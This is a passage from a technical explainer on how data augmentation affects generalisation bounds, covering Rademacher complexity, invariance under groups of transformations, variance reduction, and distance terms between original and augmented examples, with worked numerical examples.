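# Data augmentation and generalisation bounds: why the distance between original and augmented examples matters

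## Generalisation gaps, Rademacher complexity and data augmentation

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its training examples, usually alongside the originals. A developer may flip, crop, rotate or recolour photographs, and may swap words in a text for synonyms or translate a sentence into another language and back. The label normally stays the same, since a cat shifted slightly to the left is still a cat. Most modern image classifiers rely on augmentation, and it seems to help most when data are scarce. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, with and without random flips and crops. They did this fifteen times on the full training set and on half of it. Augmentation raised test accuracy in both cases, and by more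 with half the data.

Generalisation bounds are one way to explain the gain from augmentation. They are inequalities that limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. For augmented data, these bounds usually have one term for the model's flexibility and another for the distance between the altered copies and the originals. The flexibility term is older than the interest in augmentation, and most of the definitions come from it.

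### Risk, gap and excess risk

An example $z = (x, y)$ is an input $x$ with its label $y$, drawn from a distribution $D$. The loss $\ell(f, z)$ measures how badly the model $f$ does on $z$, and we assume it lies between 0 and 1. The *risk* of $f$ is its expected loss on a new example from $D$. Because $D$ is unknown, a developer cannot compute the risk, but can compute the *training loss*, the average loss over the $N$ training examples.

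The *generalisation gap* of a trained model $\hat f$ is its risk minus its training loss. Its *excess risk* is its risk minus the risk of $f^*$, the best model in the same class.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose 60 per cent of labels are 1, the rest are 0, and the inputs carry no information about the labels. The hypothesis class contains two rules, "always answer 1" and "always answer 0", with risks of 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. Training selects the rule that predicts the more common label in a sample of ten.

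- If seven of the ten labels are 1, training picks "always answer 1". The training loss is 0.3 and the risk 0.4, so the gap is 0.1. The excess risk is zero, because no rule in the class does better.
- If six of the ten are 0, training picks the wrong rule. The training loss is 0.4 and the risk 0.6, and the gap and the excess risk are both 0.2.
- An algorithm that ignores the sample and always returns "always answer 0" has a gap that averages out to zero over many samples. Its excess risk is 0.2 every time.

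So a small gap is no guarantee of a good model. There is a link between the two, though, and Sutherland (2025), in *Rademacher Complexity*, a set of lecture notes, derives it by adding and subtracting terms:

$$\text{risk}(\hat f)-\text{risk}(f^*) = \big[\text{risk}(\hat f)-\text{train}(\hat f)\big]+\big[\text{train}(\hat f)-\text{train}(f^*)\big]+\big[\text{train}(f^*)-\text{risk}(f^*)\big]$$

The first bracket is the gap. The second is never positive if $\hat f$ minimises the training loss. The third averages to zero because $f^*$ does not depend on the sample. On average, then, the excess risk is at most the largest gap of any model in the class on the sample. The only reason this bound does not apply to the algorithm in the third case above is that the algorithm does not minimise anything.

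Many textbooks use "generalisation error" to mean the risk itself. *Graph Neural Network Generalization with Gaussian Mixture Model Based Augmentation* (Abbahaddou, Malliaros and colleagues, 2025), which studies networks that take graphs such as molecules as input, instead uses the term for a difference between two risks, which is an excess risk in the sense above.

### Rademacher complexity

The largest generalisation gap in a class of models depends on how flexible the class is, and Rademacher complexity measures this flexibility. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, motivate it by imagining a sample split at random into two halves, one for training and the other for testing. The difference between a model's average losses on the two halves is a sum over all the examples, in which each loss has a plus or minus sign depending on its half. If, for almost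 any split, the class contains some model with a low loss on one half and a high loss on the other, overfitting is easy.

The definition replaces the split with independent random signs $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_N$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. For a class $\mathcal F$ of functions and a fixed sample $S = (z_1, \dots, z_N)$, the *empirical* Rademacher complexity is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_S(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i f(z_i)\Big].$$

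The empirical Rademacher complexity is the correlation between random signs and the function in the class that correlates best with them, averaged over all draws of the signs. The *expected* complexity, $\mathrm{Rad}_N(\mathcal F)$, is the average of the empirical complexity over samples of size $N$. A developer can in principle compute the empirical complexity from data, but the expected complexity depends on the unknown distribution $D$.

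Two points have only four sign patterns, so the calculation fits in a table. For functions with values $+1$ or $-1$, each entry is the highest correlation that any function in the class has with the corresponding sign pattern.

| Signs | Two constant functions | Constants plus the function (+1, −1) | All four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +, − | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −, + | 0 | 0 | 1 |
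| −, − | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

A class with a single function has complexity 0, since its correlation with random signs averages to zero. A class that can produce every pattern has complexity 1, however many points there are. For the class of two constants, the complexity drops to about 0.08 on 100 points, because a constant can correlate with the signs only through the surplus of one sign over the other, which is small. Learning from data works when the complexity falls like this as the sample grows.

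Some authors, including Abbahaddou and colleagues, put an absolute value around the sum. This doesn't change the complexity of the class of two constant functions, because that class already contains the negative of each function. But it raises the complexity of a single constant function on two points from 0 to 0.5. The constants in published bounds are therefore not always comparable.

### The standard bound

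Let $\ell\circ\mathcal F$ be the class of losses, one function $z\mapsto\ell(f,z)$ for each model $f$. If losses lie in $[0,1]$ and the $N$ examples are independent draws from $D$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\text{risk}(f)\le\text{train}(f)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_N(\ell\circ\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The last part of the bound, the *deviation term*, accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample. At 95 per cent confidence ($\delta=0.05$) it is 0.122 for 100 examples and 0.039 for 1,000. *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) also gives a version of the bound that uses the empirical complexity. Its deviation term is larger, at $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2N}$, or 0.129 for 1,000 examples.

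Each half of the proof supplies one term of the bound. Let $\Phi(S)$ be the largest value, over the class, of risk minus training loss on the sample $S$.

**McDiarmid's inequality supplies the deviation term.** It applies to functions of independent variables whose value changes only a little when one variable changes. Replacing one example in $S$ changes every training loss by at most $1/N$, so it changes $\Phi(S)$ by at most $1/N$. The inequality then implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\Phi(S)$ exceeds its average by at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2N}$. It does not bound the average itself.

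Symmetrisation supplies the complexity term by bounding the average of $\Phi$. The argument introduces a second sample $S'$ of the same size, called the "ghost sample", and writes the risk of $f$ as the expected average loss on $S'$. Moving this expectation outside the supremum can only make the expression larger, because $f$ can then be chosen to suit the particular $S'$. This leaves the expectation of the largest difference between the average losses on $S'$ and on $S$. Since $z_i$ and $z_i'$ come from the same distribution, swapping them leaves the probabilities unchanged but flips the sign of the $i$-th difference. Random signs can therefore be inserted without changing the expectation. Splitting the signed sum into a part for $S'$ and a part for $S$ gives the complexity twice, hence the factor 2.

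The class with two rules is a useful test of the bound because its true gap is easy to work out. With 100 labels, the complexity of the losses is about 0.04 (half the figure for the constants, because losses span an interval of length 1 rather than 2), so the bound on the gap is $0.08+0.12=0.20$. The actual largest gap stays below about 0.10 in 95 per cent of samples, so the bound is too large by a factor of about two, which is reasonable.

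Rademacher complexity also gives a lower bound on the gap. Awasthi and colleagues quote a result for classes that contain the negative of each function and have values in $[-1,1]$. For these classes, the average of the largest absolute gap is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{Rad}_N-1/\sqrt N)$. A class with high complexity therefore contains functions whose averages on the sample are far from their expected values, although training may not find one. Both terms concern the worst function in the class, and Bandeira and colleagues note that for large neural networks the resulting bounds are often vacuous, meaning that they allow a loss higher than the maximum possible.

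The same tools also bound the excess risk, but the deviation term is more than twice as large. In Sutherland's version, the minimiser of the training loss has excess risk at most $2\,\mathrm{Rad}_N(\ell\circ\mathcal F)+\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/N}$.

### Linear predictors and Lipschitz constants

For most classes the complexity has no simple formula. Linear predictors are the standard exception. Let $\mathcal F$ be all functions $x\mapsto\langle w,x\rangle$ with weights of length at most $B$, and suppose every input has length at most $R$. Then

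$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_S(\mathcal F)\le\frac{BR}{\sqrt N}.$$

For given signs, the weight vector that correlates best with them points along $\sum_i\sigma_i x_i$, so the complexity is $B/N$ times the average length of that sum. Squaring the length and averaging over signs cancels the cross terms and leaves only $\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\le NR^2$. The sum behaves like a random walk, which after $N$ steps of length $R$ has typically travelled $R\sqrt N$ rather than $RN$.

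With $B=5$ and $R=2$, the formula gives 1 for 100 examples, 0.1 for 10,000 and 0.05 for 40,000. Halving the complexity takes four times the data. The formula does not depend on the number of input dimensions, so adding a thousand features does not increase its value as long as the lengths stay within their limits. Awasthi and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which is smaller by only a factor of $\sqrt2$ when all inputs have length exactly $R$. For 10,000 such examples, the true complexity lies between 0.071 and 0.1.

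This is the complexity of the predictions, while the standard bound needs the complexity of the losses. The bridge is the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. A function $g$ has Lipschitz constant at most $L$ if

$$|g(x)-g(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all }x,x'.$$

The linear function with weights $(3,4)$ has the value 7 at the point $(1,1)$. Moving the point a distance of 0.1 in the direction of the weights, to $(1.06,1.08)$, raises the value to 7.5, so the output changes by five times the distance the input moved. Moving the point 0.1 at right angles to the weights leaves the output unchanged. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input distance over all directions, which here is 5, the length of the weight vector.

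By Talagrand's contraction lemma, if the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$ as a function of the prediction, the complexity of the losses is at most $L$ times the complexity of the predictions. Bandeira and colleagues apply this to a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and falls linearly to 0 as the score for the right answer rises to a chosen margin $\gamma$. This loss has Lipschitz constant $1/\gamma$, so the error rate on new data is at most the training loss plus $2BR/(\gamma\sqrt N)$ plus the deviation term. With $B=5$, $R=2$, $\gamma=1$ and 10,000 examples, the last two terms are 0.20 and 0.04. With 100 examples, the complexity term alone is 2, so the bound is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

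This constant is different from the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the *input*. The Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts, so a loss with constant 2 applied to a linear predictor with constant 5 has a constant of at most 10 with respect to the input. The contraction lemma doesn't use this second constant, but it becomes important when data augmentation changes the inputs.

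### The augmented loss

An augmentation is a random map $T$ that takes an example $z$ to an altered example $Tz$. Chen and colleagues take $T$ from a group of transformations, such as all rotations of an image, with every rotation equally likely. Abbahaddou and colleagues allow any random or deterministic generator, including one that changes the label along with the input. In both cases the *augmented loss* is the loss on an example averaged over its random copies:

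$$\bar\ell(f,z)=\mathbb E_T\,\ell(f,Tz).$$

If the only augmentation is a mirror flip with probability one half, and a model has loss 0.2 on a photograph and 0.6 on its mirror image, the augmented loss on that photograph is 0.4. Training with augmentation means looking for the model $f$ that minimises the average augmented loss $\bar\ell(f,z_i)$ over the $N$ originals $z_i$.

In practice, hardly anyone computes the expectation. Some practitioners generate $M$ copies of each example in advance and average the loss over all $NM$ copies. More commonly, they draw a fresh transformation each time an example comes up in training. Chen and colleagues show that each step of this second method follows, on average, the gradient of the augmented loss, so its target is the minimiser of that loss.

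*A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples* (2022) compares training on sampled augmented copies with training on the exact expected loss. It uses linear regression on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with small shifts as the augmentation, a setting where this loss has a formula. When there were few original examples, even enlarging the dataset fifty-fold with sampled copies did not match training on the expected loss. The difference shrank as the number of originals grew.

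### Why M copies of N examples are not NM examples

A dataset with 1,000 originals and 20 copies of each has 20,000 rows, but it is a mistake to use 20,000 as the sample size in the standard bound. Doing so would shrink the deviation term by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, about 4.5, even when the copies add no information. This happens, for example, if the augmentation leaves every example unchanged, so that the 20,000 rows are just duplicates of the original 1,000.

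Both halves of the proof fail because copies of the same photograph are not independent of each other. McDiarmid's inequality needs independent variables, and here only the blocks are independent, where a block is an original together with all its copies. Replacing one original replaces $M$ of the $NM$ rows, which can change the average loss by $1/N$, just as before. Symmetrisation can swap a whole block with its ghost, but not a single copy with a copy of another photograph.

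Mallory, Huang and Austern (2025), in *Universality of High-Dimensional Logistic Regression and a Novel CGMT under Dependence*, call this structure block dependence and say it makes the effect of augmentation hard to analyse. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (2022) surveys a general theory for data of this kind. The theory uses a graph with an edge between any two examples that depend on each other, and covers the graph with sets of mutually independent examples. For augmented data, the first set can contain the first copy of every original, the second set the second copies, and so on, which gives $M$ sets of $N$ independent examples each. The effective sample size is the number of rows divided by the number of sets, $NM/M=N$.

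Copies are not always worthless as evidence, of course. Suppose the losses on two copies of the same original have correlation $\rho$. The average over all $NM$ rows then varies as much as an average over

$$\frac{NM}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

independent rows would. With 1,000 originals, 20 copies and $\rho=0.8$ this is about 1,235, and no number of copies will lift it above 1,250. The standard bound assumes nothing about $\rho$, so $N$ is what stays in it.

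Published bounds for augmentation differ in how openly they deal with the dependence between augmented samples and their originals. Abbahaddou and colleagues use the deviation term $5\sqrt{2\ln(4/\delta)/N}$, where $N$ is the number of original graphs. For 1,000 graphs at 95 per cent confidence, this term is 0.47, which is large for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Using an enlarged count of 20,000 would reduce it to 0.10. In *RoboAug*, a paper on augmenting camera images for robots, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) first state the bound with the enlarged count, as an idealisation. They then note that their augmented samples share content and action labels with the source demonstrations, so the enlarged count is not in general the effective number of independent samples.

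The block argument holds only if each original gets its own random transformations. If a developer draws a few transformations once and applies them to every example, the blocks depend on each other too. *Gaussian and Non-Gaussian Universality of Data Augmentation* (2022) proves that this extra dependence does not fade as the numbers of examples and transformations grow, and that it can raise the variance of one statistic while lowering that of another.

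With fresh transformations, or with the exact expectation, the standard bound carries over to the augmented loss without any change of form. Each original contributes one number, $\bar\ell(f,z_i)$, and these $N$ numbers are independent for any fixed $f$:

$$\mathbb E_{z}\,\bar\ell(f,z)\le\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\bar\ell(f,z_i)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_N(\bar\ell\circ\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

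Augmentation can reduce the right-hand side only through the complexity of the averaged losses, which can be lower than that of the original losses. The left-hand side is the expected loss on *transformed* examples, which *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) calls the augmented expected risk, but a model's users care about the risk on ordinary examples. The two risks are equal if transforming the data leaves its distribution unchanged. Otherwise the bound needs an extra term to cover the difference, usually the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the input multiplied by a distance between the original examples and their transformed copies.

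## How averaging over augmented copies lowers complexity

Averaging a loss over augmented copies smooths it, and a smoother loss should correlate less with random signs. Chen and colleagues prove this for transformations that form a group and leave the data distribution unchanged.

### Groups, orbits and exact invariance

A group is a set of transformations that includes "do nothing", the combination of any two members, and a way to undo each member. The four rotations of an image by multiples of 90 degrees form a group, as does a mirror flip together with "do nothing". Crops do not form a group, because no transformation can restore the pixels that a crop removes. The *orbit* of an example is the set of all copies the group can make of it.

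If $g$ is drawn uniformly from the group, the augmented loss $\bar\ell(f,z)=\mathbb E_g\,\ell(f,gz)$ is the average loss over the orbit of $z$. For an infinite group such as all rotations, "uniformly" means according to the Haar measure, the distribution that stays the same when every draw is followed by the same fixed rotation.

*Exact invariance* means that $gz$ has the same distribution as $z$ for every $g$ in the group. In classification, $g$ changes the input but not the label, so $(gx,y)$ must have the same distribution as $(x,y)$. For mirror flips, cats facing left must be as common as the same cats facing right. This is roughly true of cats but not of printed text, and most photographs don't meet the condition when the copies are upside down. Chen and colleagues point out that adding random noise can never satisfy it.

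Under exact invariance the bound for the augmented loss needs no distance term, so only the complexity matters.

### Why the expected complexity cannot rise

The proof has three steps. The first just writes out the definition and moves the average over $g$ outside the sum:

$$\mathrm{Rad}_N(\bar\ell\circ\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_{S,\sigma}\,\sup_{f}\,\mathbb E_g\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i\,\ell(f,gz_i)\Big].$$

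All $N$ examples share one $g$ here, but the expectation of the sum would be the same if each example had its own draw of $g$.

Next comes Jensen's inequality, which for a supremum means that the largest average is at most the average of the largest values. On the left of the inequality one model has to do well on average over all transformations. On the right a different model can be chosen for each:

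$$\mathrm{Rad}_N(\bar\ell\circ\mathcal F)\le\mathbb E_g\,\mathbb E_{S,\sigma}\,\sup_{f}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i\,\ell(f,gz_i).$$

Finally, by exact invariance, $gz_1,\dots,gz_N$ are independent draws from $D$ for any fixed $g$, just like $z_1,\dots,z_N$. The inner expectation therefore equals $\mathrm{Rad}_N(\ell\circ\mathcal F)$ for every $g$, so $\mathrm{Rad}_N(\bar\ell\circ\mathcal F)\le\mathrm{Rad}_N(\ell\circ\mathcal F)$.

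The proof never uses the group structure. Any set of transformations will do, provided that each one preserves the distribution.

The last step fails for the empirical complexity of one fixed sample $S$, because $gS$ is a different set of points and may have a different complexity. A sample of one photograph is enough to show this. With a single example, the empirical complexity is half the difference between the highest and the lowest loss in the class. Suppose that a photograph and its mirror image are equally likely to turn up, and take these three models:

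| Model | Loss on the photograph | Loss on its mirror image | Augmented loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the class contains only A and B, the complexity is 0 on the photograph, where the two models have the same loss, and 0.5 on the mirror image. Averaging over the flip makes it 0.25 on both. The expected complexity is 0.25 with or without averaging, so averaging does not lower it for this class. With C added, the original complexity is 0.5 on both images, while the averaged complexity is still 0.25. Averaging now lowers the complexity because different models have the highest loss on the two images (C on the photograph and B on the mirror image), which makes Jensen's inequality strict.

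The empirical complexity computed from data may therefore rise after augmentation, but not by much, because by McDiarmid's inequality it is likely to be close to its expected value. With 1,000 examples, the rise is below 0.09 with 95 per cent probability.

If invariance is exact, the bound on the excess risk also holds for the model that minimises the average augmented loss, with $\mathrm{Rad}_N(\bar\ell\circ\mathcal F)$ as the complexity. The deviation term is the same with and without augmentation, about 0.086 for 1,000 examples at 95 per cent confidence. The theorem does not quantify the drop in complexity, which may be zero. A smaller upper bound is also weaker evidence that augmentation helps than a smaller risk would be, and Chen and colleagues describe this part of their paper as mainly pedagogical.

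### How much the variance falls

The variance of the loss gives a more definite answer. Under exact invariance, Chen and colleagues split the variance of any function $h$ of an example into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}\,h(z)=\mathrm{Var}\,\bar h(z)+\mathbb E_z\,\mathrm{Var}_g\,h(gz).$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average of $h$ over the orbit. The last term is the variance within an orbit, and averaging removes exactly this part. The formula is an instance of the law of total variance, because $\bar h(z)$ is the expected value of $h$ given only the orbit an example belongs to.

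Suppose the only inputs are two photographs and their mirror images, all equally likely. A model has losses 0.2 and 0.6 on the first pair and 0.5 and 0.9 on the second, so the variance of the loss is 0.0625. Averaging within each pair gives losses of 0.4 and 0.7, with variance 0.0225. The difference, 0.04, is the variance within the pairs. Estimating this model's risk from averaged losses is as precise as using about 2.8 times as many examples without averaging. The deviation term in the bound doesn't reflect this improvement, because McDiarmid's inequality uses the range of the losses, not their variance.

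If a model already has the same loss on every copy, the loss has no variance within orbits and averaging removes nothing. The formula also holds for a finite list of $k$ transformations, with the variance of the $k$ losses in place of the variance over the whole group. Chen and colleagues conclude that a practitioner who can use only a few copies should choose ones on which the model's outputs vary a lot. That advice depends on exact invariance, because without it the copies on which outputs vary most may be the ones with wrong labels.

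For large samples, they apply the same decomposition to the gradient of the loss and find that the variance of the fitted parameters also falls. This result concerns actual errors. In one of their simulations, they estimated the mean of a 100-dimensional Gaussian distribution that is unchanged when the order of its coordinates is reversed. Averaging over the reversal cut the mean squared error per coordinate from about 1 to about 0.5.

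### Cyclic shifts in 64 dimensions

Averaging over a larger group can have a much larger effect. A cyclic shift moves every coordinate of a vector by the same number of places and brings those that fall off the end back to the start. For example, a shift by one place turns $(1,2,3,4)$ into $(4,1,2,3)$. A vector with 64 coordinates has 64 such shifts, and averaging over all of them replaces every coordinate with the mean of the coordinates.

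Take the linear predictors $x\mapsto\langle w,x\rangle$ with weights of length at most $B$. Let the inputs be standard Gaussian vectors in 64 dimensions, which are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in all directions. Shifting them leaves their distribution unchanged. The averaged prediction is

$$\mathbb E_g\langle w,gx\rangle=\langle w,Px\rangle,$$

where $P$ projects onto the single direction $u=(1,\dots,1)/8$. Of the 64 dimensions, one survives.

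The bound $BR/\sqrt N$ also holds for the expected complexity if $R$ is the root-mean-square length of the inputs. That length is 8 for $x$ and 1 for $Px$, so averaging lowers the bound from $8B/\sqrt N$ to $B/\sqrt N$. With $B=1$ and 100 examples, the bound falls from 0.8 to 0.1. Reaching 0.1 without averaging would take 6,400 examples. The ratio of the true complexities is about 0.10 for large samples, slightly smaller than the ratio of 0.125 for the bounds.

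Zhu, An and Huang (2021), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective*, give a general formula for linear predictors that are invariant under a linear transformation. The formula leads to the same result, although for cyclic shifts they print a rate of $1/N$ where the formula gives $1/\sqrt N$. It also covers reversing the order of the coordinates. Invariance to this reversal leaves 32 of the 64 dimensions, so the bound falls only to 0.71 of its original value.

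In the example, averaging discards 63 of the 64 directions in which a predictor could vary. This adds no approximation error if the true function doesn't vary in those directions either. Exact invariance guarantees that it doesn't, because if $(gx,y)$ and $(x,y)$ have the same distribution, the expected label is the same at every point of an orbit.

Suppose instead that the label is the first coordinate, $y=x_1$. The distribution of inputs is still shift-invariant, but the distribution of input-label pairs is not, because after a shift the label no longer matches the first coordinate. The complexity still falls to one eighth, as before, but the best shift-invariant linear predictor is now the mean of all 64 coordinates, with a squared error of $63/64$, or about 0.98. This is barely better than always answering 0, which has an error of 1, while the best predictor without the restriction has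 an error of 0.

### Averaging predictions and averaging losses

The example averaged predictions, whereas augmented training averages losses. For the squared loss the difference between the two is a variance:

$$\mathbb E_g\big(\langle w,gx\rangle-y\big)^2=\big(\langle w,Px\rangle-y\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_g\langle w,gx\rangle.$$

The first term on the right depends only on the part of $w$ along $u$, and the variance depends only on the rest of $w$. Training on the full augmented loss therefore sets the rest to zero, which makes the predictor exactly invariant.

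Dao, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, extend this to other smooth convex losses and to kernel classifiers. A kernel classifier is a linear predictor applied to a vector of features $\phi(x)$, which a fixed formula computes from the input. Let $\psi(x)=\mathbb E_T\,\phi(Tx)$ be the average feature vector over the augmented copies of $x$, and let $l(s;y)$ be the loss for a score $s$ and label $y$. Dao and colleagues expand the loss on each copy as a Taylor series around the score $\langle w,\psi(x)\rangle$. The linear term averages to zero because $\psi(x)$ is the mean, which leaves

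$$\mathbb E_T\,l(\langle w,\phi(Tx)\rangle;y)\approx l(\langle w,\psi(x)\rangle;y)+\tfrac12\,l''(\langle w,\psi(x)\rangle;y)\,\mathrm{Var}_T\langle w,\phi(Tx)\rangle.$$

Roughly, augmentation replaces the features of each example with their average over the copies and penalises weights that give different scores to different copies. For the logistic loss, the factor $l''$ is 0.25 at a score of 0 and 0.018 at a score of 4, so the penalty acts mainly on examples near the decision boundary. The transformations don't have to form a group, but they have to be local, meaning that they change the features only a little, because otherwise the later terms of the series matter.

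Dao and colleagues tested the approximation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with rotations, crops and blurs. Using both the averaged features and the variance penalty matched the true augmented loss more closely than using the averaged features alone. Compared with using the variance penalty alone, it also reduced disagreement with the predictions of a model trained on the true loss by a factor of six to nine.

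Another of their experiments suggests that in kernel models most of the gain comes from averaging. They rotated images by up to 15 degrees, and also rotated the test images to make the task harder. Ordinary augmentation raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 39.4 to 45.3 per cent. Using averaged features instead gave 45.2 per cent in less than half the training time.

The result was different for LeNet, a small convolutional network that learns its own features. On CIFAR-10, averaging the features gave nearly the same model as no augmentation, and Dao and colleagues suggest that the variance penalty may be the dominant effect there. Their derivation assumes a convex loss, so it is only a guide for neural networks.

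### When augmentation helps, and when a better learner exists

None of this shows that augmented training makes the best use of an invariance. Shao, Montasser and Blum study whether it does in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*. They use the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework, which measures learning by how many examples a learner needs to reach an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with high probability. They don't require the data distribution to be exactly invariant. Upside-down cars may be far rarer than upright ones, or may never occur, as long as turning a car over doesn't change its label.

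They measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which a class can produce every possible labelling. They also define a VC dimension *across orbits*, which considers only sets where each input comes from a different orbit. Suppose the natural data are 100 upright images, the group contains 360 rotations, and the class can label all the rotated versions in any way. The VC dimension is then 36,000, but only 100 across orbits.

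Augmentation clearly helps when some model in the class is right on all natural examples and all their copies. Augmented training then needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension across orbits divided by $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Shao and colleagues also prove that for any class there is a group for which the VC dimension across orbits is at most 5, but a learner that doesn't know the group needs a number of examples proportional to the full VC dimension.

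Data augmentation can still be far from optimal, because it applies the invariance only to the training examples and not to the test example. A small instance of one of their constructions shows the problem. The inputs are the whole numbers from −20 to 20, excluding 0, and the transformation changes the sign. Each rule in the class assigns 1 to exactly ten positive numbers and 0 to all other inputs. The natural data come only from the ten positive numbers that the true rule labels 0.

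Suppose the training data contain four of these ten numbers. Augmented training must return a rule from the class, and that rule answers 1 on ten positive numbers. The rule can answer 0 on the four numbers in the training data, but if its ten are picked at random from the other sixteen, it will be wrong on an average of 3.75 of the remaining six natural inputs. A learner that considers the orbit of the test input does better. Every rule answers 0 on negative numbers, so if a number and its negative share a label, that label must be 0. This learner is therefore always right, even without training data. Shao and colleagues construct a general algorithm along these lines and prove that it needs close to the smallest possible number of examples.

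Augmentation can also do harm if the class has a model that is right on the natural data but none that is also right on the copies. Suppose the natural images show land birds on land and water birds on water, and the augmentation swaps the backgrounds. The class contains two rules that look only at the background. One answers "water bird" whenever the background shows water, and the other does the opposite. Without augmentation, a single labelled image is enough to find the correct rule. With augmentation, each rule is right on one of the two copies of every image, so both have an augmented loss of 0.5. If a learner can't tell originals from copies, the number of examples it needs grows with the number of distinct images, even if it is free to use rules other than these two.

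Rademacher complexity does not detect this problem. Both rules have the same augmented loss on every image, so the class of augmented losses contains a single constant function and its complexity is 0. The proof that complexity cannot rise doesn't apply here, since water birds on land never occur naturally, but the complexity still falls because augmentation removes the only difference between a perfect rule and one that is always wrong. In this setting, the optimal learner needs information about which examples are originals.

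### Bounds that count representative examples

For models that are already invariant, by whatever method, Zhu and colleagues bound the complexity by counting how many examples are really different from each other. A *sample cover* is a subset of the training inputs from which the transformations can recover all the others, exactly or to within a distance $r$. The *sample covering number* $m_r$ is the size of the smallest such subset. If all models in the class are invariant and have outputs between $-B$ and $B$, then

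$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_S(\mathcal F)\le24B\sqrt{\frac{m_0}{N}}.$$

An invariant model gives the same output for all inputs that the transformations can turn into the same representative, so only the $m_0$ representatives count. Because the complexity can never exceed $B$ and the bound has a large constant, the bound is informative only if $m_0$ is less than $N/576$, or about 87 images for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. As Zhu and colleagues note, no two images in CIFAR-10 are rotated versions of each other. For rotations, $m_0$ therefore equals $N$, and the bound is 24 times the largest possible complexity.

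A positive $r$ lets similar images share a representative, so a larger $r$ gives a smaller cover. A larger $r$ also increases the error term, which is at most $4\kappa r$, where $\kappa$ is the Lipschitz constant of the models.

Zhu and colleagues also propose the covering number as a way to choose augmentations before any training. They estimated it on samples of images and then trained ResNet18, a standard image network, with each augmentation. These are their results for CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, with covering numbers for 1,000 images and $r=9.4$:

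| Augmentation | Covering number | Test accuracy (%) | Training minus test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 60.1 | 39.9 |
| Flip | 945 | 66.5 | 33.5 |
| Rotation up to 30° | 921 | 67.8 | 32.2 |
| Crop | 863 | 72.4 | 27.5 |

The ranking of augmentations by covering number matches their ranking by accuracy. On ShapeNet, a collection of 3D objects, changing the viewpoint gave by far the smallest covering number. It also gave the best accuracy with 100 training images per class, 78.1 per cent compared with 67.8 per cent without augmentation.

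The sizes don't match nearly as well. A flip lowers the covering number by about half a per cent and the accuracy gap by 16 per cent. Even the covering number for crops, 863 out of 1,000, is far too high for a useful bound. The comparison also rests on only a few augmentations. Zhu and colleagues picked the best version of each network by its test accuracy, which makes the reported accuracies somewhat too high. The covering number also ignores labels, so a transformation that turned cats into dogs could score very well. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues recommend the measure only for transformations that a developer already believes to be safe.

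## How the distance between original and augmented examples enters the bound

Without exact invariance, a bound on the risk needs a distance term. Chen and colleagues proved a bound with such a term for groups of transformations. *Recursive Time Series Data Augmentation* (Aboussalah, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) gives a version for time series that uses the distance between each series and its augmented copy. Abbahaddou and colleagues restated this version for graphs.

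The *pairwise distance* is the expected distance between an example and its own augmented copy:

$$\Delta=\mathbb E_z\,\mathbb E_T\,\|Tz-z\|.$$

If an augmentation leaves half of the examples unchanged and moves the rest by 0.2, $\Delta$ is 0.1. The bound also requires a constant $L$ such that the loss of every model in the class is $L$-Lipschitz in the input.

### Splitting the excess risk into five differences

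Let $\hat f$ be the model that minimises the average augmented loss on the $N$ originals, and $f^*$ the model with the lowest risk. Write $\overline{\text{risk}}(f)$ for the expected augmented loss of $f$ on new data, and $\overline{\text{train}}(f)$ for its average augmented loss on the training sample. Adding and subtracting these quantities splits the excess risk, $\text{risk}(\hat f)-\text{risk}(f^*)$, into a sum of five differences:

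| | Difference | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | $\text{risk}(\hat f)-\overline{\text{risk}}(\hat f)$ | $L\Delta$ |
| $u_2$ | $\overline{\text{risk}}(\hat f)-\overline{\text{train}}(\hat f)$ | $2\,\mathrm{Rad}_N(\bar\ell\circ\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2N}$ |
| $u_3$ | $\overline{\text{train}}(\hat f)-\overline{\text{train}}(f^*)$ | $0$ |
| $u_4$ | $\overline{\text{train}}(f^*)-\overline{\text{risk}}(f^*)$ | $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2N}$ |
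| $u_5$ | $\overline{\text{risk}}(f^*)-\text{risk}(f^*)$ | $L\Delta$ |

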